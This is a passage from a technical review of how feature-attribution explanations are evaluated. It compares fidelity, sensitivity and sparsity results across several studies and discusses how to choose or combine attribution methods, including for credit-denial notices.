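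For the function with a context feature, smoothing the map worsens its ordinary deletion score but improves its robust deletion score, defined here as the average deletion score of one fixed map over noisy values of $g$, with noise of 0.2. Lower scores are better. On ordinary deletion at the actual input, the raw map scores 0.25 and the smoothed map 0.75. But the raw map's order is correct for only 38% of the noisy values, and its robust deletion score is 0.559, compared with 0.441 for the map smoothed with noise of 0.2. Higher robust fidelity is an advantage for someone who wants one explanation to cover a group of similar inputs, but it doesn't mean that the map is more accurate for the input it was made for.

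Using the median also has a drawback when the model switches between features, because medians work best against occasional outliers and this model's fluctuations are not outliers. With noise of 0.05 and many copies, the median map is $(1,0)$ at $g=0$, identical to the raw map, and $(0,1)$ at $g=0.15$, so the sensitivity is still 1.414. With noise of 0.2, $x_2$ is the relevant feature for most copies at every value of $g$, so the median map is always $(0,1)$, which is perfectly stable but wrong at the actual input.

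MeTFA's significance test can also make maps sparser with little loss of fidelity. The researchers applied it to a method that finds which surroundings influence how a model labels parts of an image. The significant regions were far smaller than the original ones and kept more than 99% of their fidelity under common kinds of noise.

### Stability across retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. This doesn't settle whether lowering sensitivity costs fidelity, because "stable" here means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, which is a different property from low sensitivity. "Complete" means that the ranking covers all the features without ties, and is unrelated to the completeness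 property of Integrated Gradients. The rankings are also global, based for example on the average absolute SHAP value over many inputs, and don't explain a single prediction.

The proof is short. Suppose an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information about credit risk. Training with different random seeds can then produce equally good models, some of which rely more on income and others more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for some models and the debt ratio first for others, so it can't keep the same order for all of them, as a stable ranking must. A tie would avoid the contradiction, but a complete ranking doesn't allow ties. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

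They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy, DASH, averages SHAP importances over many separately trained models and reports a tie where features are interchangeable. With at least 25 models, the rate of ranking flips falls below 1%. Like smoothing, DASH gains stability by averaging, but it averages over models instead of inputs, so its result describes the group of models and may not describe the one in use.

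Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes and the model stays fixed. In this setting, the three properties can coexist. For example, the linear model $f=3x_1+2x_2$ has the gradient map $(3,2)$ at every input, so the map's max-sensitivity is zero. The map also has zero infidelity for every perturbation and ranks the two features without a tie. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal throughout the data, retraining could produce $2x_1+3x_2$, which makes almost the same predictions but reverses the ranking. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how faithful and insensitive a map of one fixed model can be, and a perfect max-sensitivity score doesn't guarantee that the explanation will stay the same after retraining.

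## Results when the same maps are scored on several measures

Studies that compute several scores for the same maps most directly test two claims: (a) sparse maps score better on insertion but are more sensitive, and (b) low-sensitivity maps score worse on deletion. Their results conflict, largely because they compare different sets of methods.

### Segmentation models: a conflict between stability and deletion

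The clearest support for claim (b) comes from segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues explained three such networks on two photo collections, SBD and Pascal VOC. For each image, they took the region of the most common object class and explained the network's average probability for that class within it.

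They compared four kinds of map. Region masking covers the cells of a fixed grid and scores each cell by how far the average probability falls. Elementwise gradients multiply the activations in one of the network's layers by their gradients, position by position, while pooled gradients first average the gradients over the whole layer. DEA, their own method, combines the elementwise gradient map $G$ with the region-masking map $R$:

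$$A=0.65\,G\,(1+0.35\,R)+0.35\,R$$

The deletion test replaces the highest-scoring fifth of the region's pixels with the mean colour and reports the relative fall in probability, so here a higher value is better. The insertion test restores the same pixels in an image otherwise filled with the mean colour. Stability is the average correlation between the original map and the maps for altered copies of the image (with noise, blur, changed brightness or contrast, or a horizontal flip).

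| Dataset | Map | Fall on deletion | Gain on insertion | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBD | Elementwise gradients | 0.223 | 0.226 | 0.978 |
| SBD | Region masking | 0.453 | 0.097 | 0.827 |
| VOC | Elementwise gradients | 0.287 | 0.060 | 0.978 |
| VOC | Region masking | 0.522 | 0.031 | 0.821 |

Higher is better in every column. Elementwise gradients were the most stable of the four methods, but deleting their top pixels had only about half the effect. DEA came between the two extremes, beating elementwise gradients on deletion in all 17 runs and region masking on stability.

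Region masking leads on the deletion test partly because the method and the test are almost the same procedure. It scores each cell by how much masking that cell lowers the same probability that the deletion test measures. Its lead would probably shrink under a test that removed pixels differently.

Pooled gradients scored highest on insertion on both datasets (0.281 and 0.123), and region masking scored lowest. Sakib and colleagues suggest that insertion tends to favour broader maps, which would contradict the insertion half of claim (a). But they didn't measure breadth, and one of their own observations doesn't fit this explanation. DEA scored higher on insertion than region masking on both datasets (0.114 against 0.097, and 0.074 against 0.031), even though its maps were tighter in the cases they examined closely. The insertion gains on SBD varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation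 of almost 0.2 for both gradient methods.

### Image classifiers: stability and fidelity together

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) scored nine methods on four ImageNet classifiers and found nearly the opposite pattern. They measured fidelity as insertion minus deletion on 1,000 images, and average sensitivity on 100 of those images. Each cell in the table below gives fidelity (higher is better), then sensitivity (lower is better). Ra-NEM is their method. IBA finds how much of the image can be replaced with noise without harming the prediction, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

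| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 / 0.204 | 0.468 / 0.168 | 0.395 / 0.179 | 0.506 / 0.058 |
| RISE | 0.568 / 0.263 | 0.253 / 0.395 | 0.532 / 0.354 | 0.336 / 0.438 |
| IBA | 0.531 / 0.184 | 0.311 / 0.079 | 0.522 / 0.305 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 / 0.284 | 0.321 / 0.107 | 0.502 / 0.378 | 0.254 / 1.626 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 / 1.360 | 0.332 / 1.756 | 0.313 / 0.975 | 0.456 / 1.104 |
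| Gradient | 0.396 / 0.893 | 0.158 / 2.667 | 0.296 / 0.923 | 0.325 / 0.846 |

The stable methods mostly had good fidelity, whereas they should have had poor fidelity if claim (b) held across these methods. Across all the methods tested, the rank correlation between high fidelity and low sensitivity is 0.80 for ResNet50, 0.39 for ConvNeXt, 0.62 for VGG16 and 0.60 for ViT. It stays positive for all four classifiers if Ra-NEM is left out.

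These correlations are rough because each classifier was tested with only eight or nine methods. Some methods also go against the trend. On VGG16, Ra-NEM was the most stable method but only fifth on fidelity, and on ViT, Integrated Gradients was second on fidelity despite its high sensitivity. The tables don't give deletion separately, so a stable method could have done badly on deletion and made up for it on insertion. The scale of the maps may also matter, since the value of 2.667 is too large for maps with unit norm.

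The contrast with segmentation probably arises because the two studies used different kinds of gradient maps. Those of Sakib and colleagues come from an internal layer, as Grad-CAM maps do, and such maps are usually smooth. The gradient and Integrated Gradients maps of Møller and colleagues work on individual pixels and fluctuate much more. So "gradient methods" were the most stable group in one study and the least stable in the other, and whether more stable methods appear less faithful depends on which methods are compared.

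### What maximising the curves does to the other scores

Møller and colleagues trained a neural network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps with good insertion and deletion curves. At each training step they add random noise to the pixel scores, choose a random number $k$, and keep the $k$ pixels with the highest noisy scores. They fill in the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjust Ra-NEM to raise the classifier's probability for its original class.

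Maximising these curves could easily make maps unstable. Suppose a model outputs 1 if features A and B are both present, $c$ if C is present but A and B are not both present, and 0 otherwise. Inserting the features in the order A, B, C gives a score of 0.5 whatever the value of $c$. The order C, A, B scores 0.493 if $c=0.49$ and 0.507 if $c=0.51$. A tiny change in the input that moves $c$ from just below 0.5 to just above it therefore moves C from last place to first in the highest-scoring map.

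Ra-NEM avoided this instability. It was the most stable method on VGG16 and ViT and the third most stable on the other two classifiers. The noise in its training may be one reason. If an important pixel scores only slightly higher than its competitors, noise often pushes it out of the top $k$, so training favours wide gaps between scores, which R2ET also aims for. Another possible reason is that a single network has to explain every image, so it can't match each image's best order exactly.

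Low sensitivity would be worthless if the maps ignored the classifier, so Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights and compared the new maps with the old ones. The average rank correlation was only 0.051. They call this result unsurprising. A large change is expected because Ra-NEM takes the classifier's internal features as its input, and random weights scramble those features.

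The effect on sparsity is unknown. The paper lists complexity among its measures, but its tables contain no values for it. Complexity values would be hard to interpret anyway, because training fixes only the order of the pixels, and the sizes of the scores don't represent effects on the output.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues) also trains a network on both tests, weighting insertion and deletion equally. Its method, AHA, can refine an image's map by fine-tuning the explaining network on that image for a few steps. The scores below are averages over 50,000 ImageNet images and three baselines (black, mean colour and blur). TIS, a method for transformers, removes sets of image patches.

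| Classifier | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.286 |
| ViT-B/16 | TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.122 |
| ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM | 0.627 | 0.275 |
| ConvNeXt | AHA | 0.591 | 0.174 |
| ConvNeXt | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.608 | 0.158 |

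On ConvNeXt, AHA's deletion score was more than a third better than Grad-CAM's, but its insertion score was slightly worse, even after refinement. On ViT-B/16, AHA's unrefined maps did slightly worse than TIS on insertion and only marginally better on deletion. AHA's maps have sharp, pixel-level detail, while those from Grad-CAM and TIS are coarse, so both results fit the earlier finding that spread-out maps score better on insertion and sharp maps score better on deletion. Training on both tests reduced this conflict but did not remove it.

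AHA's advantage also shrinks when a measure uses the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their ranking. Schinagl and colleagues compared AHA on 5,000 images with MDA, a method that optimises the insertion and deletion curves separately for each image. AHA led on the two measures that use only the ranking, scoring 0.716 to MDA's 0.624 on insertion minus deletion and 0.555 to 0.498 on ROAD. MDA led 0.497 to 0.471 on the magnitude-aligned version of the insertion and deletion tests (MAS), which also uses the sizes of the scores.

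Another of their experiments raises doubts about what high curve scores mean. They used maps from an AHA network trained for one classifier, ViT-B/32, to explain another, ViT-B/16. The maps scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, below the 0.715 of AHA's own maps for ViT-B/16 but above the 0.624 that MDA reached by optimising on ViT-B/16 itself. Accurate classifiers probably rely on much the same parts of an object, so a network that has learned where those parts usually are can score well without explaining the particular model.

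Without refinement, AHA computes a map from the image and the class alone, so the classifier influences it only through the earlier training. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on pictures of sunglasses that all contained a small white circle. The classifier learned to use the circle, but the unrefined map still highlighted ordinary features of the class. The circle gained attribution only as refinement proceeded. A map that stays the same when the model changes may look stable, but it has poor fidelity to the new model.

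### Averaging over noise, models and baselines

*NoiseGrad*, by Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, is an early study that measured fidelity, sensitivity and sparsity together. The NoiseGrad method averages gradients over copies of the model with noisy weights, and FusionGrad combines this with SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the input. The researchers tested these methods on 256 pictures of handwritten digits placed on photographic backgrounds. They measured fidelity with faithfulness correlation and sparsity with the Gini index, and estimated max-sensitivity from 10 noisy copies of each picture.

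| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Gini index (higher is sparser) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

The plain gradient's maps were the sparsest and the most sensitive, which agrees with the second half of claim (a). But NoiseGrad's maps were sparser than SmoothGrad's and less than half as sensitive, so sparser maps aren't always more sensitive. Sensitivity seems to depend more on how the maps are averaged than on how sparse they are.

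Fidelity rose as sensitivity fell. This goes against the spirit of claim (b), but doesn't test it directly because the study didn't include deletion. It agrees with Sarpong and Commey, who note that smoothing often improves both infidelity and max-sensitivity. The gains in fidelity were small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.15. Averaging gradients of opposite sign also shrinks them, which lowers max-sensitivity unless the maps are rescaled.

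When Bykov and colleagues used Integrated Gradients instead of the plain gradient as the starting point, adding noise with FusionGrad improved all the qualities they measured, including sparsity. Their statement that adding noise naturally makes maps less sparse therefore does not always hold.

**Averaging over baselines.** *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 methods on nine measures, using two classifiers and three datasets of photographs. The rows below all show forms of Integrated Gradients. The noise baselines are images of random pixels, and the tests replace removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour.

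| Baselines and paths | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Faithfulness correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black baseline, straight path | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| One noise baseline, straight path | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.22 | 0.074 |
| One noise baseline, 16 random paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.32 | 0.078 |
| 16 noise baselines, straight paths | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.37 | 0.207 |

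Using 16 noise baselines instead of one improved the deletion score by 29% and the insertion score by 32%, so the two tests need not conflict when a setting mainly removes noise from the ranking. Averaging 16 paths from a single baseline produced roughly three-quarters of the deletion gain and nearly two-thirds of the insertion gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from averaging of any kind. Faithfulness correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores, hardly changed with more paths but nearly tripled with more baselines.

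Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did surprisingly badly, scoring only 0.01 on insertion minus deletion. A random order would score zero on average, because the insertion and deletion tests use the same baseline. Part of the gap between the black and noise baselines may come from the test, since random noise is on average closer to the mean colour than black is, and Picard and colleagues showed that rankings depend strongly on the baseline. This doesn't affect the comparison between one noise baseline and 16, because both draw from the same distribution.

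Kavak and Wachinger measured neither sparsity nor sensitivity to input changes, so their results don't settle either claim. They do report "class sensitivity", but this compares the maps for two different classes of the same image, and a large difference between them is desirable.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with one generated by a trained flow model, which gradually turns random noise into realistic images. Running the flow backwards from the input gives a baseline specific to that image. To test stability across training runs, they trained the flow with three random seeds and compared the resulting maps. A second round of training, which straightens the paths, raised the rank correlation between the maps from 0.66 to 0.88 and reduced their pixel variance from 0.0032 to 0.0010.

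This kind of stability concerns randomness in training the flow model. The input stays the same, so the result doesn't measure max-sensitivity, and the comparison of the two training rounds doesn't include deletion. In separate deletion tests on CIFAR-10, the baseline also affected which path-based method did best. The flow did best when blur replaced the pixels, while a diffusion model's path did best with zeros. The lead with zeros, 0.444 to 0.456, is tiny compared with the standard deviations of more than 0.9.

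Kavak and Wachinger tested the same idea by changing one component at a time. They first straightened the generated paths while keeping both ends fixed. For a diffusion model, this improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3, while for a flow model it improved 10 and worsened 13. They then shuffled the image-specific baselines so that they no longer matched their images. This improved deletion in all 12 settings, though it should have done harm if the matching helped. The generative models seem to have helped mostly by supplying a better baseline than black.

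### Why comparing methods can't isolate sparsity

Switching from one attribution method to another changes more than sparsity. Region masking and elementwise gradients, for example, also differ in resolution, in how they obtain their scores and in how they rank pixels. If the sparser of two methods is also more sensitive, any of these differences could explain the higher sensitivity. Comparing more methods doesn't solve the problem, because methods of the same type tend to share several properties.

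Rescaling the non-negative scores of a finished map, for instance by squaring them, isolates sparsity. But this leaves insertion and deletion results unchanged, so it can show only how sparsity affects sensitivity and the measures that use the size of the scores.

Rescaling also allows a fairer comparison between two methods. Suppose a small input change turns method P's map from $(0.9,\,0.1)$ into $(0.8,\,0.2)$, and method Q's from $(0.7,\,0.3)$ into $(0.6,\,0.4)$. Both maps move by a Euclidean distance of 0.141, so the methods look equally stable, although P's map is sparser. Raising Q's scores to the power 2.59 and dividing by their new sum makes its first map as sparse as P's, $(0.9,\,0.1)$, and turns its second into about $(0.74,\,0.26)$. Q's map now moves by 0.225, so Q is less stable than P at equal sparsity.

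Varying a setting within a method shows which scores a user can improve together. In *Learn to Rank*, for instance, three refinement steps visibly concentrated the maps and improved both insertion and deletion. This doesn't show that concentration caused the improvement, because refinement optimises the two tests directly and also reorders the pixels. Measuring max-sensitivity before and after refinement would show whether it made the maps less stable. Rescaling the refined maps to their original sparsity would then show how much of any change in sensitivity came from concentration.

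The weight of 0.65 in DEA can also be varied. Lowering it to 0 gives pure region masking, and raising it to 1 gives a map dominated by gradients. Sakib and colleagues report that DEA's deletion score stayed better than that of elementwise gradients at weights from 0.5 to 0.8. Plotting stability against deletion over the whole range would show whether the two trade off gradually, or whether some weight achieves most of the gain in deletion with little loss of stability.

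None of the six studies whose results appear above reports all four of sparsity, sensitivity to input changes, insertion and deletion for the same maps. *NoiseGrad* lacks insertion and deletion, and the other five give no sparsity values. *FRInGe* reports infidelity and the Gini index, but uses the Gini index only to describe the maps. Its infidelity test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, so it measures fidelity to small changes, and its results may not agree with those of tests that remove whole features. *NObSP* (2026) reports faithfulness correlation and sparsity for tabular data, and warns that no single measure is neutral across families of attribution methods.

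*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes each map sparse before smoothing it, then measures the share of pixels whose attribution is guaranteed to be robust. It also measures how quickly the model's confidence falls when these certified pixels are deleted. Varying only the degree of sparsity would show how it affects both results within one method. The test would need to delete the same number of pixels each time, because changing the sparsity can also change how many pixels are certified.

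## Choosing and reporting a method when the scores conflict

When no attribution method is best on every score, the choice depends on who will use the maps and how they will interpret them. This holds even for users who care only about fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model for which three fidelity measures each rank a different map first. The model's output is 20, and removing each feature on its own lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the top two features of each map.

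| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The infidelity test here removes one feature at a time, so the first map predicts every change exactly. But it has the worst sufficiency, because its top two features produce an output of only 1 when the other two are removed. Removing the third map's top two features leaves only that same pair, so the third map has the best comprehensiveness. All nine scores are exact, so more precise measurement can't show which map is best.

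### Three choices in every fidelity measure

Shanklin and colleagues break a fidelity measure down into three choices. The evaluator decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They describe eight measures this way, including these five:

| Measure | Comparisons | What counts as good | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
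| Infidelity | random changes to the input | a small squared gap between predicted and actual change | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random subsets of one size set to the baseline | predicted and actual changes that rise together | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the top features removed | a large fall in output | none (one comparison) |
| Area over the perturbation curve, a relative of the deletion score | the top 1, 2, 3… regions replaced | a large fall in output | mean |
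| Insertion | the top 1, 2, 3… features restored | a high output | mean |

A user who reads the attribution scores as predictions of how the output will change needs infidelity or faithfulness correlation. Comprehensiveness and the perturbation curve suit a user who takes the map to mean that the prediction depends on the top features. Insertion suits a user who takes it to mean that those features are enough to produce the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for fidelity doesn't favour any of these readings, so the choice between them has to depend on the intended use.

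This argument doesn't apply to every disagreement between measures. If two tests differ because one damages the image more, the difference is a measurement error, and the validity checks described earlier are the right response. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a difference caused by the baseline may or may not be a measurement error. Their scheme leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model.

### Reasons for a credit denial

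In the United States, a lender that denies credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Official guidance says these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for models too complex to read directly. The procedure groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's log-odds of default and those of an approved reference profile. The denial notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

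Shanklin and colleagues find that this setting justifies some of the procedure's choices. A notice explains why the bank denied an application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. Both purposes are reasons to use a reference profile that only just qualifies. The procedure allows one, but the bank's illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. The legal support for a borderline profile is weaker than these reasons, because one example in the guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but another uses all applicants.

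The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds by 4 but have no effect separately. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

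Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. They also don't examine whether the setting justifies the procedure's other two choices, which are what counts as good and how to combine the results. A bank could at least compute both sets of scores. Where they differ, the factors interact, and someone should review the case before the bank sends the notice.

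### Which qualities help people with which tasks

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested how an attribution's properties affect people's performance. They wrote their own models, which let them construct attributions with chosen properties instead of comparing named methods such as LIME and SHAP. One type had the highest possible fidelity. The other types had to be sparse, robust (low in sensitivity) or both, and had the highest fidelity possible within those constraints.

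Participants worked with imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge couldn't help them. There were three tasks:

- **Forbidden feature:** decide whether a doctor had used a trait that was off limits.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** decide whether a risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed.
- **Forward simulation:** predict whether the model would call an alien healthy or sick, with or without time pressure.

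Nofshin and colleagues first ran the tasks on simulated users (small decision trees) and used the results to form hypotheses. They then recruited 287 people online and analysed data from the 156 who passed comprehension checks. Each person saw one type of attribution, studied 10 solved examples and answered 30 questions. The median group size was 10.

The simulations predicted 17 differences between types of attribution. Seven held among all participants, and 13 held among the better-performing half of each group. None went significantly in the opposite direction.

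The clearest result came from the forbidden-feature task, where the highest-fidelity attributions beat each of the other three types (p < 0.01). The model often used the forbidden feature only slightly, and an attribution that drops small scores can hide this. In the counterfactual simulation task, the model followed a steady trend with ripples, much like the earlier function $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$. Robust attributions captured the trend and did best in this task, but across all participants their advantage was significant only over the sparse ones.

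Results for forward simulation were noisier. The simulations predicted that sparse attributions would be best under time pressure because people would have less arithmetic to do. For that condition, the results table shows no significant differences when all participants are included, but the text reports that sparse attributions beat the highest-fidelity ones (p < 0.01). That result may cover only the better-performing half of participants.

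The figure of 13 out of 17 deserves caution because selecting the better half of each group after the test narrows the spread within groups, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Nofshin and colleagues also chose models in which the qualities conflict, and favoured test questions on which the simulated users had shown an effect. The study therefore shows that the best quality can depend on the task, but not how often this happens with ordinary models.

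According to their written strategies, many participants given robust attributions in counterfactual simulation ignored them and worked out the model's behaviour from the solved examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that these attributions were easier to ignore because they didn't change from one alien to the next. If so, low sensitivity helped partly by making the explanation less distracting, which is a poor reason to choose a stable method.

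### A selection procedure

The four methods below and their scores are invented for illustration. The methods explain a loan model with 20 features, and every map has a Euclidean norm of 1. A random feature order scores 0.45 on both insertion and deletion.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Features holding 90% of the magnitude (fewer is sparser) |
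| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Q | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 4 |
| R | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 5 |
| S | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 12 |

**Minimum requirements.** If the bank requires a method to beat the random order by at least 0.10 on both tests, Method S fails, even though it is by far the most stable. Its maps may be nearly the same for every applicant. Other sensible requirements are that the maps change when someone randomises the model's weights, and that the fidelity scores remain good within each group of applicants. Subhash and colleagues call this last property homogeneity, and warn that explanations can be more accurate for some groups than for others.

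**A method can be discarded if another beats it on every score.** Q beats R on all four scores, so the bank can discard R. This step would not have removed S, because no other method is as stable. Minimum requirements should be applied first, so that a method that ignores the model can't eliminate one that reflects it. Small differences should also be checked image by image or applicant by applicant. If Q's lead over R is within the noise, the bank can keep both and prefer the one that needs less computation.

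Discarding methods works only with a short list of measures. If two methods are equally good and chance decides which one scores better on each measure, the probability that one of them scores better on every measure is 50% with two measures, 12.5% with four and 0.2% with ten. With a long enough list, almost every method is best on some measure, so almost none can be discarded. The bank should therefore choose its measures before it sees the results.

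**The choice between the two remaining methods, P and Q, depends on the use.** A compliance officer who wants to know whether the model uses an applicant's sex should prefer P, because missing a small influence is the worst error in that job. Q is the better candidate for short notices to applicants. It names fewer factors and is more likely to give similar applicants similar reasons, though it scores 0.06 worse on each fidelity test. Before choosing Q, the bank should find out whether P's instability comes from the method or the model. If the model treats similar applicants differently, Q's maps would hide a problem that the bank ought to fix.

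### How a weighted sum can reverse the choice

It is tempting to skip this reasoning and add the scores up. Suppose the bank gives fidelity (insertion minus deletion) a weight of 0.7 and stability a weight of 0.3. Fidelity is 0.54 for P and 0.42 for Q. The total then depends on how the bank scales the numbers:

| Scaling | P | Q | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores, subtracting sensitivity | 0.198 | 0.219 | Q |
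| Sensitivity as a share of 2, the largest possible distance between two maps | 0.288 | 0.257 | P |
| Best method gets 1 and worst gets 0 on each quality, all four methods | 0.700 | 0.729 | Q |
| The same, without S | 0.700 | 0.475 | P |

Every row uses the same weights and maps. Halving the sensitivity values halves their influence, which is enough to change the winner. In the last two rows, the choice between P and Q depends on whether S is included, even though the bank has already rejected S. The fidelity of S is so low that including it makes the gap between P and Q look small.

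A weighted sum can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose three methods score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two qualities, where higher is better. No method is better than another on both qualities. But if the weights sum to 1, the third method always totals 0.4 and at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more, so the third never ranks first.

Stating the trade-off directly is clearer. Moving from P to Q loses 0.12 of fidelity in exchange for a 0.35 reduction in max-sensitivity. People who know what the maps are for can judge whether that is worthwhile, and changing the units doesn't affect their answer.

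### Combining methods instead of choosing one

A user can also average the maps of several methods. Bhatt and colleagues prove that if the weights are positive and add up to 1, the combined map's average sensitivity is at most the weighted average of the originals. For fixed weights, the proof doesn't support their stronger claim that the combination is at most as sensitive as any single method. For example, averaging two methods with sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.6 guarantees only that the result is at most 0.4, so it may be more sensitive than the first method alone.

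AVA (Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents) aims to lower sensitivity by averaging the Shapley values of the training examples nearest to the input, giving closer examples more weight. It reduced average sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. Max-sensitivity improved less, and on a dataset of iris flowers the improvement was negligible (1.20 to 1.18). On the hospital records, the attributions also became less sparse, with entropy rising from 2.33 to 2.61.

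Bhatt and colleagues report no fidelity scores for AVA, which is a serious gap. AVA's average leaves out the input's own Shapley values, so if the model treats a patient differently from similar patients, AVA explains the model's predictions for the similar patients instead. Bhatt and colleagues' methods for lowering entropy can also lose information.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, calculate the best weights separately for each prediction. For infidelity, a combined map $\phi_\omega=\sum_i\omega_i\phi_i$ satisfies

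$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_\omega)=\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_i)-\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(I^\top(\phi_i-\phi_\omega)\big)^2\right]$$

The last term measures how much the original maps disagree, and it can't be negative. Suppose removing some features lowers the output by 1.0, and two maps predict falls of 0.6 and 1.6. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. An equal average predicts 1.1, which has an error of 0.01, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 bring the error to zero. But if the maps predict 1.2 and 1.6, both are too high. The equal average has an error of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the first map alone, so the best weights use only the first map.

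The search can put all the weight on one map, so the optimal combination is never worse than the best single method on the score being optimised. In practice, the search uses a limited number of random perturbations. Decker and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting loss is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ perturbations, so halving this bound takes four times as many perturbations. They used 50 perturbations to find the weights and 200 new ones to test them.

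The guarantee covers only the optimised score. The table shows results for seven gradient-based methods and their combinations on ResNet18, averaged over 500 ImageNet photographs. Lower is better in every column. The last column gives the change in the model's confidence after ROAD removes the top 10% of pixels.

| Map | Average sensitivity | Infidelity, zero baseline | ROAD, top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
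| Integrated Gradients | 0.838 | 3.14 | −0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.483 | 3.21 | −3.09 |
| Equal average of all seven | 0.529 | 3.16 | −2.21 |
| Weights optimised for fidelity | 0.471 | 2.82 | −2.66 |
| Weights optimised for stability | 0.410 | 2.97 | −3.36 |
| Weights optimised for both | 0.427 | 2.83 | −3.30 |

All three optimised combinations beat the equal average on every score, even though the weights for fidelity came from a test with a blurred baseline. Optimising for stability gave the best ROAD result, so low sensitivity didn't conflict with a deletion-style test here. Guided backpropagation may partly explain this, because it was the best single method on both scores and would tend to receive a large weight. It is also known to be insensitive to the model, which neither score would show. Methods that fail a minimum requirement should be left out of the combination.

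Optimising one quality can still harm another. On VGG16, weights chosen for fidelity gave an average sensitivity of 0.644, worse than the 0.596 from equal weights. In a separate experiment on DenseNet121, weights chosen for stability gave an infidelity of 2.678, higher than the 2.604 from SmoothGrad alone. Decker and colleagues recommend optimising both qualities together, which requires adding two scores with different units. They rescale each score first, and the choice of rescaling affects the balance for the same reason as in the loan example.

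Stability is also slow to optimise, because it requires new maps from every method for each altered copy of the image. Finding the weights for seven methods on DenseNet121 took about 1.5 seconds when optimising for fidelity and 37 seconds when optimising for stability. Most of the benefit of combining methods comes from the first few. On ResNet18, infidelity was 2.69 with two methods, 2.46 with three and 2.43 with all seven.

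The combined map is also harder to interpret, since methods such as Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient measure different things. Decker and colleagues take absolute values before combining the maps, so a loan applicant can't tell from the result which factors helped and which hurt. For a notice that must give reasons, one method with a clear meaning is usually preferable to a mixture with slightly better scores.

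### What a report must state

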